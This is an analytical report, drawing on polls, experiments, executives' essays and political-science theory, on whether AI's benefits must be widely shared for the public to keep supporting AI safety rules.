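# Whether AI's Benefits Must Be Widely Shared for the Public to Keep Supporting AI Safety Rules

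## What the question asks and how it can be tested

AI safety rules are binding requirements meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). They include testing before release, review by outside experts, and government power to block or delay dangerous systems. Most people in most countries surveyed want AI regulated, yet many doubt that they will gain much from AI themselves. Safety rules cost money and slow companies down, and legislatures can repeal them, so continued public support matters. Some people argue that this support won't last unless AI's benefits reach most citizens. Others expect people who benefit from AI to want fewer restrictions on it. Still others think fear of harm and distrust of the companies affect support much more than benefits do.

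### Support for AI, for safety rules and for other curbs

Pollsters and commentators often lump together attitudes that people can hold separately. One is support for AI. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 US voters, 48% said that AI's benefits outweigh its harms and 52% said the opposite. People who like AI may also support acceleration, meaning policy that speeds AI up by removing rules, subsidizing development or pushing adoption. For example, a draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Clarksville, Arkansas, the city council authorized up to $50 billion in bonds to equip a data center, which houses the computers AI runs on. Residents then petitioned for a referendum, according to McCauley's *Voters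 have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

Support for safety rules is a different attitude. Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous AI models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is looser because it relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

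Other curbs are restrictions with different aims or a blunter form, such as bans, job protections and taxes on automation. On November 3, 2026, American towns and counties passed five full bans on data centers, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). Trapnell noted in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) that voters worry about water, electricity, noise and land, so a vote to keep a data center out of an Ohio town is weak evidence that residents want AI models tested before release.

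The line between safety rules and blunter curbs is somewhat blurry. The SAFE AI Act would let a government body limit how fast companies' models gain abilities, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This report treats limits tied to a specific danger as safety rules, but not a ban on every system stronger than today's.

People can like AI and also want rules for it, and Verasight's figures show that many do. 48% of its respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, but only 9% preferred minimal regulation. At least 39% must therefore have thought the benefits outweigh the harms and also wanted some or significant regulation.

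### Whose benefit, and when

"Benefit" also needs defining. Public opinion depends on perceived benefit, meaning what people believe AI gives or will give them, which may differ from what it does give. People may expect a personal benefit for their own household or a societal benefit for the country. Political scientists call the corresponding motives "pocketbook" and "sociotropic". *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, by Grant, Green and Evans, sets out to compare these motives as sources of demand for AI regulation in Britain and the United States. The two can conflict in the same person, such as a radiographer who expects AI to catch cancers earlier but also to take her job.

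AI's gains are concentrated when they go mainly to a small group, such as AI companies, their investors or highly paid workers. A country can grow richer on average while most households get nothing, so a survey respondent who says that AI will be good for the country has not said that its benefits will be widely shared.

The time period a survey question covers also matters, because someone may save an hour a week with a chatbot today and expect to lose a job to a better one in five years. Surveys differ a lot in the period they ask about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. In a Verasight survey, 51% of voters agreed that AI will improve their daily life. The two surveys used different answer options,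 samples and time horizons, so the gap between 17% and 51% is little evidence that people are much more hopeful for themselves than for their country.

### What "necessary" and "sustaining" require

If shared benefit is necessary for lasting support, no public will keep backing AI safety rules for long unless it believes the gains are widely spread. One good example of a public that saw little shared benefit but still backed the rules year after year would disprove this claim. One month's poll would not be enough, because the claim is about support after the rules have begun to burden people.

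Other patterns bear on the claim less directly than they seem to. If a country shares AI's gains widely and its people still turn against safety rules, then sharing the gains is not enough to keep their support, but it could still be necessary. If gains become concentrated and support falls, that is consistent with necessity but doesn't prove it, because a scandal at the regulator or the fading memory of an accident could have caused the fall instead. Shared benefit might also make support more likely or firmer without being necessary, and much of the evidence can test only this weaker claim.

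Support is sustained only if it lasts through events that would weaken it, such as a recession, a change of government, or a delay to a product people wanted. The record so far is short. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share wanting more regulation was six points higher in October 2026 than in December 2025. By then, Congress had passed none of the three bills described above, so respondents had not yet experienced the downsides of such rules.

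### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why the effect of sharing the gains is hard to predict. Suppose that people care only about themselves. A safety rule spares each person harm worth 60 but reduces that person's gain from AI, *g*, by 10%. A ban spares each person harm worth 250 but eliminates the gain. Compared with having no restriction, the rule is worth 60 − 0.1*g* to that person and the ban is worth 250 − *g*.

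| Gain from AI | Value of the rule | Value of the ban | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 50 | Ban |
| 500 | 10 | −250 | Rule |
| 1,000 | −40 | −750 | Neither |

A person is better off with the ban than with the rule when 250 − *g* is more than 60 − 0.1*g*, which means *g* is below about 211. They are better off with the rule than with no restriction when 0.1*g* is less than 60, which means *g* is below 600. The rule's natural supporters are therefore people whose gains are between about 211 and 600.

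If ten people share a total gain of 5,000 equally, each gains 500 and all ten want the rule. If one of them gets 3,200 and the other nine get 200 each, nine want the ban and one wants no restriction, so the rule is nobody's first choice. But if the equal shares double to 1,000, all ten want no restriction. Wider sharing can therefore increase or reduce support for the rule, depending on where people's gains end up relative to the thresholds.

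The thresholds also depend on what people believe about the rule. If they think it reduces their gain by 20%, the upper threshold drops from 600 to 300 and the lower one rises to about 238, so people support the rule only in the narrow range between the two.

In the unequal case, the nine people who gain 200 prefer the ban, but they still prefer the rule to no rule (40 against 0). A poll that offered only "rule" or "no rule" would therefore find 90% support for the rule and miss the demand for a ban.

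The example leaves out several things, including trust, fairness and concern for others. Someone who expects the regulator to do a poor job, or the companies to write the rule for their own benefit, will not believe that it prevents harm worth 60. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of US adults said that regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are designed mainly to protect the public. A person who gains 500 might also vote for the ban out of anger that a neighbor gained 50,000. Concern for others could lead someone who gains 1,000 to accept the rule for the sake of people in more danger.

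Researchers disagree about how far self-interest explains people's actual opinions. The British research institute NatCen points to work suggesting that political ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest or perceived benefit to society does. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no effect of left-right ideology across seven countries, but they found that people who see AI as risky want more regulation.

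The example also ignores differences in political influence. The person with 3,200 at stake has more reason to organize than any of the nine people with 200, and more money to do it with. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

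### How to read polls and survey experiments

A poll's margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled. Fox News cautions in its own polling that question wording and order can also influence results, and on AI they plainly do. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, with a margin of error of about four points, according to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Some of that spread reflects real differences between the policies. A clearer example from the same poll is a proposed ban on a local data center, which was worded the same way both times it was offered. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but by 38% when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards.

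Small differences in the wording of a survey question can matter. In Verasight's April survey, 57% of voters wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, but when asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% named the companies and 28% the government. These results are consistent, because people can hold companies responsible for safety and still want regulation, just as they hold carmakers responsible for brakes and still want inspections. But anyone who saw only the answers about responsibility might conclude that voters want the industry to police itself.

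Respondents can agree that AI needs oversight without giving anything up. Forced-choice questions try to fix this by making people pick between two stated options, so that they see a drawback or a competing aim. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* is an example, and its title states the drawback of strict rules. But whoever writes the question also picks the alternative, and changing only the alternative shifted support for the data center ban by 19 points.

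Most polls can establish only correlation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with income, but richer people differ from poorer people in many ways besides what AI might do for them. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly varying one thing between respondents and comparing their answers.

The most common version in this field is the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one with 14,239 people in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either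 other feature. That figure somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. But the proposals did not vary in who gains from AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg note that they measured opinion at a single point in time, so the experiment cannot show whether sharing AI's benefits sustains support for safety rules.

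An older conjoint experiment, Ehret's (2022) *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, addresses gains more directly. It showed 932 people in five countries pairs of algorithms and asked which one to prohibit. If an algorithm created new jobs, the chance that people would prohibit it fell by 13 percentage points in Germany and 14 in the United Kingdom. If it put people like the respondent at high risk of unemployment, the chance rose by 15 and 11 points. The new jobs went to society at large, so gains for others affected these choices about as much as a threat to oneself. The result is suggestive, but the samples were small and dated from 2019. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so the experiment can show which features make people more likely to choose an algorithm for prohibition, but not how many people want a ban at all or what they think of a testing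 requirement.

Salience, the last of these, is how much an issue matters when people vote or act. According to Mills, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said after the November 2026 midterms that AI ranked last among the things that drove votes, at 1%. Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans put AI among their top five priorities in October, up from 7% the previous December. These findings are compatible because people can rank an issue in their top five without it deciding their vote. When salience is low, legislators are freer to listen to organized groups, whatever people tell pollsters about rules. Salience can also change abruptly when a question gets its own line on the ballot. In the 2026 midterms, for example, the side favoring limits on data centers won 40 of 41 local contests.

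## The view that shared benefit is a condition of public consent

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave the best-known version of this view at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. He said the AI industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI unless the results improved health, education, public services and business competitiveness "across all sectors, small and large". The transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026) shows that his condition for permission was usefulness. He said the benefits must be "much more evenly spread" when explaining what would keep AI from being a financial bubble. According to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026), he said the telltale sign of a bubble would be that only technology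 groups were benefiting. An economy in which every bank and drugmaker profited from AI while wages stood still would pass that test. The question of whether the surplus from AI meant fewer workers came from his interviewer, Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock.

By June, Nadella was talking more about gains going to a few companies. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the public would not tolerate a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world", and that the industry had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*. In a podcast interview, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), he said that an AI economy "can't be about three firms" and that it would not end well if models were impressive but the economy grew at 2%. Two days later he posted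 an essay warning against a world in which every company cedes value to "a few models that eat everything they see", which drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. In July he applied the idea to towns, saying that a community that hosts a data center should believe the center is good for local schools, tax revenue, water and electricity prices, according to Business Today's *Create jobs, do not replace them* (2026).

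OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper released on April 6, 2026 as a starting point for debate, argues that past technological transitions made societies richer only with "proactive political choices". The magazine editor Nathan Gardels quotes it at length in his essay *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The paper points to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, which followed electricity, the combustion engine and mass production, and brought labor protections, safety standards, safety nets and wider schooling. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people, would need a more ambitious political response. If AI ends up benefiting only a few, OpenAI wrote, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise". This is a claim about AI's purpose and doesn't predict how voters would react.

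Gardels adds a reason to expect AI's benefits to be concentrated. Growth has reached ordinary households mainly through wages, and as machines produce more of the value, more of the income goes to their owners. He says the richest 10% of Americans already own 93% of shares.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that if AI comes to do most mental work better than people, growth will be fast and inequality extreme, and the hard part will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". He sees hostility to data centers as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", and he expects those anxieties to keep surfacing indirectly until someone offers convincing answers to them. If he is right, economic worry should predict votes against data centers better than living near one does,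 and towns should go on objecting after a developer has dealt with the water and noise problems. Amodei offers no data on either prediction, and the voters in Trapnell's account named local concerns.

### From consent to AI to support for safety rules

These are mostly claims about public consent to AI's energy use, the building of data centers and the use of AI in ordinary work. A public that withdrew this consent might well want stricter safety rules. TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point'* summarized Nadella's Davos warning as a prediction that people would reject AI's energy use, which is quite different from predicting that they would stop wanting dangerous models tested.

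Amodei and OpenAI also treat safety and shared benefits separately. Amodei supports mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases because of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that escape control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. He discusses sharing the gains in a separate section on the economy. OpenAI lists broad prosperity and reduced risk as separate principles and does not make either depend on the other.

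The nearest thing to a link is in an earlier essay. In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worried that job losses and concentrated wealth might force societies to face AI's other dangers "in an environment of public anger and perhaps even civil unrest". He also had a warning for billionaires who resist a well-designed tax on AI wealth: "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". Extended from taxes to safety rules, the argument goes like this:

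1. People with no share in AI's gains have no reason to prefer careful rules to a ban.
2. Politicians take up their anger and campaign for something cruder.
3. Safety rules that distrusted companies endorse look self-serving.
4. Measured rules therefore lose their supporters.

The claims about politicians and company endorsements are empirical. The opening claim is partly logical and partly psychological, and the conclusion follows only with a further assumption.

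### Whether people without a share would want a ban

Someone who gains nothing from AI and cares only about themselves would lose nothing under a ban, which would remove more danger than testing does. This follows from the assumptions, as in the invented example above. Only evidence can show whether real people believe they have no share in AI's benefits and, if they do, whether they reason this way.

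Many people think the gains will go to others. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates*, a blog post on the politics of an AI backlash, cites a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults in which 68% said AI would primarily benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations" and 10% said it would benefit the working or middle class. The post also cites a study of both AI experts and the public, in which 76% of the experts but only 24% of the public said AI would benefit them personally.

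Yet 85% of the British respondents also wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. If both figures come from the same sample, as the post implies, then at least 53% of respondents expected the rich to gain most but still wanted stronger safety laws. So feeling excluded has not stopped people from asking for safety laws. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because people who would prefer a ban will also say yes to stronger laws, and people who think the rich will gain most may still expect to gain a little themselves.

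It is too strong to say that people with nothing to gain from AI have no reason to prefer careful rules to a ban. They may think a ban unenforceable, fear that a rival country would ignore it, or have a relative who needs a drug that AI might help find. It is more defensible to say that they have less reason. The AI Policy Institute's data center question suggests that many are open to such rules, since a local ban lost much of its support once the alternative included safeguards.

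### Whether politicians would organize the anger

A post on the blog Artificial Futures predicts that "an opportunistic political force" will notice the anti-AI mood and build a professional movement around it, with the demand "ban it". The post argues that writers on AI governance imagine far too mild a backlash, in which worried citizens ask for regulation and sensible officials supply it.

The blogger gives three reasons. First, radical slogans beat moderate programs, and since the arrival of social media, condemnation by elites no longer cancels that advantage. Second, many voters are already concerned about AI. In the British survey, the "Alarmed Populists" and the "Disengaged Traditionalists" make up 45% of the population, and 97% of the first group and 83% of the second are concerned. Even the group most favorable to AI is split, with 42% excited and 46% concerned, and the blogger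 doubts that its members would turn up at a town hall to defend a data center. Third, and most important to the blogger, nobody has made a public case for AI. Voters hear that it will take jobs, help terrorists and perhaps end humanity, so a populist only has to ask why anyone is building it.

Events in 2026 gave this forecast mixed support. Local limits on data centers won nearly everywhere they were on the ballot. But AI came last among the issues that drove votes in the midterms, and the main AI safety bills before Congress would create regulators rather than bans. The British figures measure concern, which is a poor guide to how much an issue matters to voters, so the post's claim that these voters would mobilize as soon as a movement appeared is a guess. A politician who wanted to scrap the rules and speed up AI development could also use simple slogans.

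One can accept the blogger's forecast of a radical backlash and still doubt that sharing AI's gains would prevent it. The blogger notes that the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years even though many people liked it, and argues that a technology most people think they don't need should be easier to ban. But if wide enjoyment did not protect alcohol, widely shared gains might not protect AI either. The blogger's own remedy is to start making the case for AI now, based on ordinary users' good experiences, rather than to redistribute the gains.

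### Whether company support taints the rules

Critics on opposite political sides were suspicious of OpenAI's April paper. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, noted that it appeared while the company was under pressure from a coming stock market listing. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics called the paper's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors regulation, said public fear had made it untenable for technology executives to oppose every rule, so their next best move was to put themselves "in the driver's seat". The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) placed the paper among schemes for "the entanglement of business and government".

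Those are professional critics, and ordinary voters may care less about who is behind a rule. The argument does fit the Verasight finding that far more Americans think industry-drafted rules serve the companies than think they serve the public. But drafting a rule is a larger role than endorsing one, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, who would write the rules mattered much less than whether the rules aimed at safety. A direct test would describe the same testing requirement to all respondents and tell a random half that OpenAI supports it.

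Even if people do distrust rules that AI companies endorse, the concentration of AI's gains may not be the reason. They might distrust the companies over privacy, or over the companies' own warnings of catastrophe, and payments to the public would not address either concern. An offer to share the gains can also meet the same distrust. OpenAI's paper proposed a fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and critics still doubted the company's motives.

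### Whether measured rules would lose their supporters

The conclusion assumes that people who would prefer a ban refuse to accept a rule as second best, but in the invented example they did accept it. The rule would lose their support only if something else happened. Campaigners might persuade them that the rule is a sham that protects the companies, or a legislature might present a ban and a rule as competing options.

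Amodei's June essay also gives a reason to expect the opposite. He thinks that a "remarkable public backlash", along with clear evidence of AI's dangers and an early taste of its economic effects, has made policymakers "unusually open to forward-looking actions". People worry about AI, he writes, because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real". On this reading, careful rules have a chance of passing only because people are angry. He was less hopeful in his January essay, where he complained that the backlash was unfocused and that its proposed remedies, such as data center bans, missed the real problems. Both judgments can be right if public anger first helps to pass rules and people later demand more than those rules offer, but it is too early to tell whether that happens with AI.

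Even if every step of the argument held, shared benefit would not be strictly necessary. A regulator with no ties to the AI companies might avoid the suspicion people feel toward them, and a talented politician could campaign for testing as angrily as another campaigns for a ban. Either could sustain support for safety rules while the gains stayed concentrated. I think the argument can defend a weaker claim, that concentrated gains make careful rules more fragile.

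### Who gains from the argument

An obvious objection is that the executives who make this case profit from it. Microsoft sells the software and computing on which other companies build, so it would have more customers in an economy that spreads AI's value across many firms. Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, calls this "the ecosystem business". Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* adds that Microsoft needs to keep a few AI labs from capturing the value, because it would then depend too heavily on them. OpenAI, which is worth $852 billion, has "an existential financial interest" in wide adoption, according to the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. Companies can also promise to share future gains without giving up much today, and the promise may win them tolerance for building quickly now.

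The reply to these critics is that an argument can be sound whoever makes it, and several of them agree. Ojha thinks Nadella is "probably right". Searchlight finds a solid base of redistributive ideas in OpenAI's paper and wants lawmakers to hold the company to them. The concern also extends beyond executives. BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) reported that more than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, called for urgent policies on AI's economic impact in July 2026. However, some of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a call for economic policy does not amount to a prediction about support for safety rules.

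A speaker's motive still matters when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Nadella's forecast that the public will withdraw its permission is largely his own impression of public opinion, so his interest in the matter is a reason to discount it. Interest may also influence what an executive counts as sharing. Nadella mostly means that every company gets to use AI, which a household whose wages haven't risen might not consider a share of the benefits. And if voters do dismiss whatever distrusted companies endorse, the case for sharing AI's gains is less likely to persuade them because its most prominent advocates are those companies' chief executives.

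## The view that widely shared benefit would weaken support for rules

Sharing AI's gains widely could also weaken support for safety rules. Someone whose income, medical care or daily work depends on AI has more to lose when a regulator delays a new model, so the public may be less willing to restrain AI if most people gain from it. In the invented example, all ten people stopped wanting the rule when everyone's gain doubled from 500 to 1,000.

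Some people who want AI to spread faster hope for a similar effect. A writer in City Journal says their task is to "build a durable constituency for AI deployment" against the public backlash.

### How dependence could make restraint harder

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes public support for AI as one of the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of more advanced AI. The restraint would be a ban on training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. To enforce it, governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that undermined the limit, and check that other countries complied.

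Barnett argues that the most visible downsides of restraining AI will grow as it becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life. The danger of continuing to develop AI would probably outweigh those downsides, but voters would notice the downsides first. Investors are also paying for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so a halt would hurt them too.

People may also like what AI does for them. Barnett's examples are automating dangerous work, contributing to medical breakthroughs, and serving as a companion or assistant. AI companies might promise such benefits from future systems, and those promises can matter as much as benefits people already have, because a ban on larger models would take away the future ones. For example, a patient waiting for an undiscovered drug may oppose a halt as firmly as someone AI has already helped cure.

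Barnett acknowledges that job losses and the misuse of AI by malicious people might counteract this support, but doesn't estimate which effect would be larger. Sharing the gains could reduce the effect of job losses. If a government paid displaced workers well out of AI's profits, fewer of them would have a reason to want AI restrained.

Barnett describes society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies as reversible. A legislature can limit campaign spending more easily than it can persuade hospitals to give up software they have reorganized their work around. In this part of the paper, Barnett argues about what may happen but offers no polling to show that dependence has reduced support for restraint so far.

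### Leaving existing systems running

Barnett suggests that rules restraining AI development should let people keep using the AI systems they already have. This is possible because training a model and running it are separate activities. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. A government could therefore prohibit very large training runs without restricting today's chatbots and medical software.

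The exemption would make a halt more acceptable because users would give up only future improvements. Suppose the person in the invented example who gains 500 from AI gets 350 of that from systems already in use. A ban on all AI would take away the full 500 and prevent 250 of harm, leaving them 250 worse off. A ban on new models would take away only 150, so if it prevented the same amount of harm, it would leave them 100 better off, compared with 10 under the ordinary safety rule. The exemption could therefore also draw support away from milder rules. In practice, a ban on new models would prevent less harm than a full ban, since existing systems do some of the damage.

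The exemption also works only if governments act early. Barnett argues that once a company has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, so governments would have to monitor how people run AI as well as how companies train it. If rival countries didn't trust that monitoring, they might have to switch their chips off, and people would lose benefits they already had.

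Anthropic's customers briefly experienced this kind of loss in June 2026. After a White House directive of June 12 banned foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's latest models, Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. The episode fits Barnett's reasoning about existing systems, although neither article shows that the complaints changed the government's mind. It also suggests why testing before release should be easier to defend, since it delays a model before customers rely on it.

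### When users protect a company from regulation

Research on older technology companies offers better evidence about dependence. The political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed*, argue that companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber have "platform power" because large numbers of people use their services every day and would be angry at a politician who disrupted them. Politicians expect this anger and hold back, even if the company hasn't lobbied them or threatened to move jobs elsewhere. When American cities proposed rules that Uber disliked, the company often added a tab to its app that let riders send their objections to the city government.

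This power has limits. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions drew attention to possible tax evasion by Uber drivers. The largest union, 3F, paid for comic videos about Uber undermining the welfare state. The videos got more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen think the campaign succeeded because it appealed to Danes as taxpaying citizens rather than as customers.

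They also point out that people depend on their electricity company without loving it, and that this dependence makes them want the state to regulate it. AI may be closer to electricity than to Amazon in this respect. In 2018, 74% of people in an international survey trusted technology businesses to do what is right. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that only 26% of US voters have positive feelings about AI, while 46% have negative ones. The comparison is rough, because trust in an industry is different from feelings about a technology. But if people come to need AI without liking the companies that sell it, their dependence could increase demand for rules.

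Culpepper and Thelen accept that consumers have no reason, in theory, to oppose a rule that leaves a service as convenient as before, but they cite research in which people said they valued privacy and then gave it up for slightly lower prices or a little more convenience. AI users who support testing in a survey might likewise be less patient when it delays a product they want.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

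The economist Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why a large group may fail to act even when all its members want the same thing. Each member knows that their own contribution will make no noticeable difference, and that if the group wins, they will benefit whether they helped or not. Self-interested people therefore contribute nothing unless someone forces them to or offers them a separate reward for taking part.

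Suppose a proposed testing law would cost each of five AI companies $1 billion, and a $50 million campaign would make the law 10 percentage points less likely to pass. The campaign is worth $100 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for it alone. Now suppose the law would spare each of 250 million adults harm worth $100, and a campaign of the same size would make it 10 points more likely to pass. That campaign is worth $2.5 billion to the public. But if one person gives $10, the law becomes only 0.000002 percentage points more likely to pass, which is worth about two ten-thousandths of a cent to the donor.

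Businesses have this advantage because most industries have few firms. Olson cited a list of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. But business as a whole is a large group, and Olson thought it had no special advantage on broad national questions. If the theory is right, AI companies should be better at winning an obscure exemption in a testing law than a national argument about whether AI needs regulation.

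Large groups can overcome the problem by offering members something else. The American Medical Association gave doctors technical journals and help with malpractice suits, and Olson considered its political power a by-product of those services. A union could campaign for AI rules in the same way, using dues from workers who joined for other reasons.

Voting is another exception, because it takes so little effort that people do it without considering how much influence they have. Olson quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would not give twenty shillings to restore their exiled royal family, but that "if a mere vote could do it, there would be twenty to one." The 2026 ballots on data centers fit this pattern. Residents who would never have paid for a lobbyist only had to mark a ballot, and the side favoring limits nearly always won.

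### How sharing the gains would change the politics

Olson's theory concerns who organizes and doesn't predict which policies the public will favor. The political scientist James Q. Wilson focused more on the policy itself, asking who would gain from it and who would bear its burdens. He distinguished four kinds of regulatory politics in a 1980 book, which is reviewed in *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982). The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

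| Wilson's term | Who gains from the policy | Who pays for it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Many | Repealing tests so that companies can release models sooner |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Many | A few | Requiring a few companies to test their models |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A few others | Making AI companies pay publishers for training data |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | Requiring tests that delay a service everyone uses |

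When a few firms gain from AI and everyone bears the risk, the politics of a safety rule are entrepreneurial. The firms that would pay for the rule are organized and the people it would protect are not, so it usually needs a politician or campaigner to rally them. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter from Princeton, shows how hard this can be with the example of stronger background checks at gun shows, which about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favor but the gun lobby has defeated in Congress several times. Future victims of gun violence can't organize because they don't know they will be victims, and the same is true of future victims of an AI accident.

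Wider sharing would move the rule toward majoritarian politics, because ordinary people would also lose some benefits if the rule caused delays. But the result depends on how the benefits are shared. If competition cut AI companies' profits and passed the gains on to customers, the companies would have less reason to fight the rule. If customers gained while the companies kept their profits, the companies would still be organized and would have millions of possible allies, much as Uber had its riders. Making citizens shareholders in AI companies could have a similar effect.

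Wilson's scheme assumes that people can tell who will gain and who will lose. DeLong notes the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows. AI is a good example, since a worker today can't be sure whether better models will raise their pay or eliminate their job. The Princeton chapter adds that politics shapes who gains and who loses, so the chapter sorts policies by which side is organized.

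Recent events fit these theories only in part. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, points to a stalled AI bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and says that only one side was organized at every stage. Some AI investors also spend heavily to oppose regulation. Yet Anthropic's Amodei supports mandatory testing, so AI firms don't all lobby for speed. Politicians may also respond to an unorganized public if they fear it will punish them at the next election. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one over organized opposition.

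### Opposing a halt and opposing tests

If wide benefit weakens support for safety rules, heavy users and optimists should oppose those rules more than other people. Barnett's argument doesn't establish this, because it is about a ban on large training runs. Some of the measures Barnett recommends adopting now are much milder, including mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, outside audits and permanent inspectors at AI companies. Someone who relies on AI at work could accept all of these and still fight a ban, because a ban would withhold the next model indefinitely, while tests might delay it by a few months.

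The Verasight figures showed that many US voters were enthusiastic about AI and also supported rules. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a similar survey result in Europe, where people used AI, saw its benefits and still demanded rules and protection.

Other results give the view some support. In an exploratory comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. These people may well expect to gain more from AI than most. But they also preferred government control to control by technology firms more strongly than others did, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of regulation.

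Benefit could also weaken support indirectly, by making AI seem less dangerous. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a statistical model of survey answers to estimate that 84% of people who strongly disagree that AI makes life easier see AI as uncontrollable, compared with a still substantial 47% of those who strongly agree. This is a correlation, so the explanation may instead be that fear of AI keeps people from noticing its benefits.

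Support for the rules could still weaken later. Barnett is concerned about a society that can no longer manage without AI, and most of the people in these surveys probably still could.

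## The view that support for rules depends on risk and trust

A third view holds that public support for safety rules depends little on how AI's gains are shared. On this view, people want the rules because they think AI is dangerous and don't trust the companies to handle the danger. An airline passenger can likewise want aircraft inspected without caring how airlines split their profits. Support would last as long as people believed AI was dangerous and trusted someone to deal with the danger.

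### Who wants restrictions

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 to study support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced systems. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favor both, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to favor restrictions.

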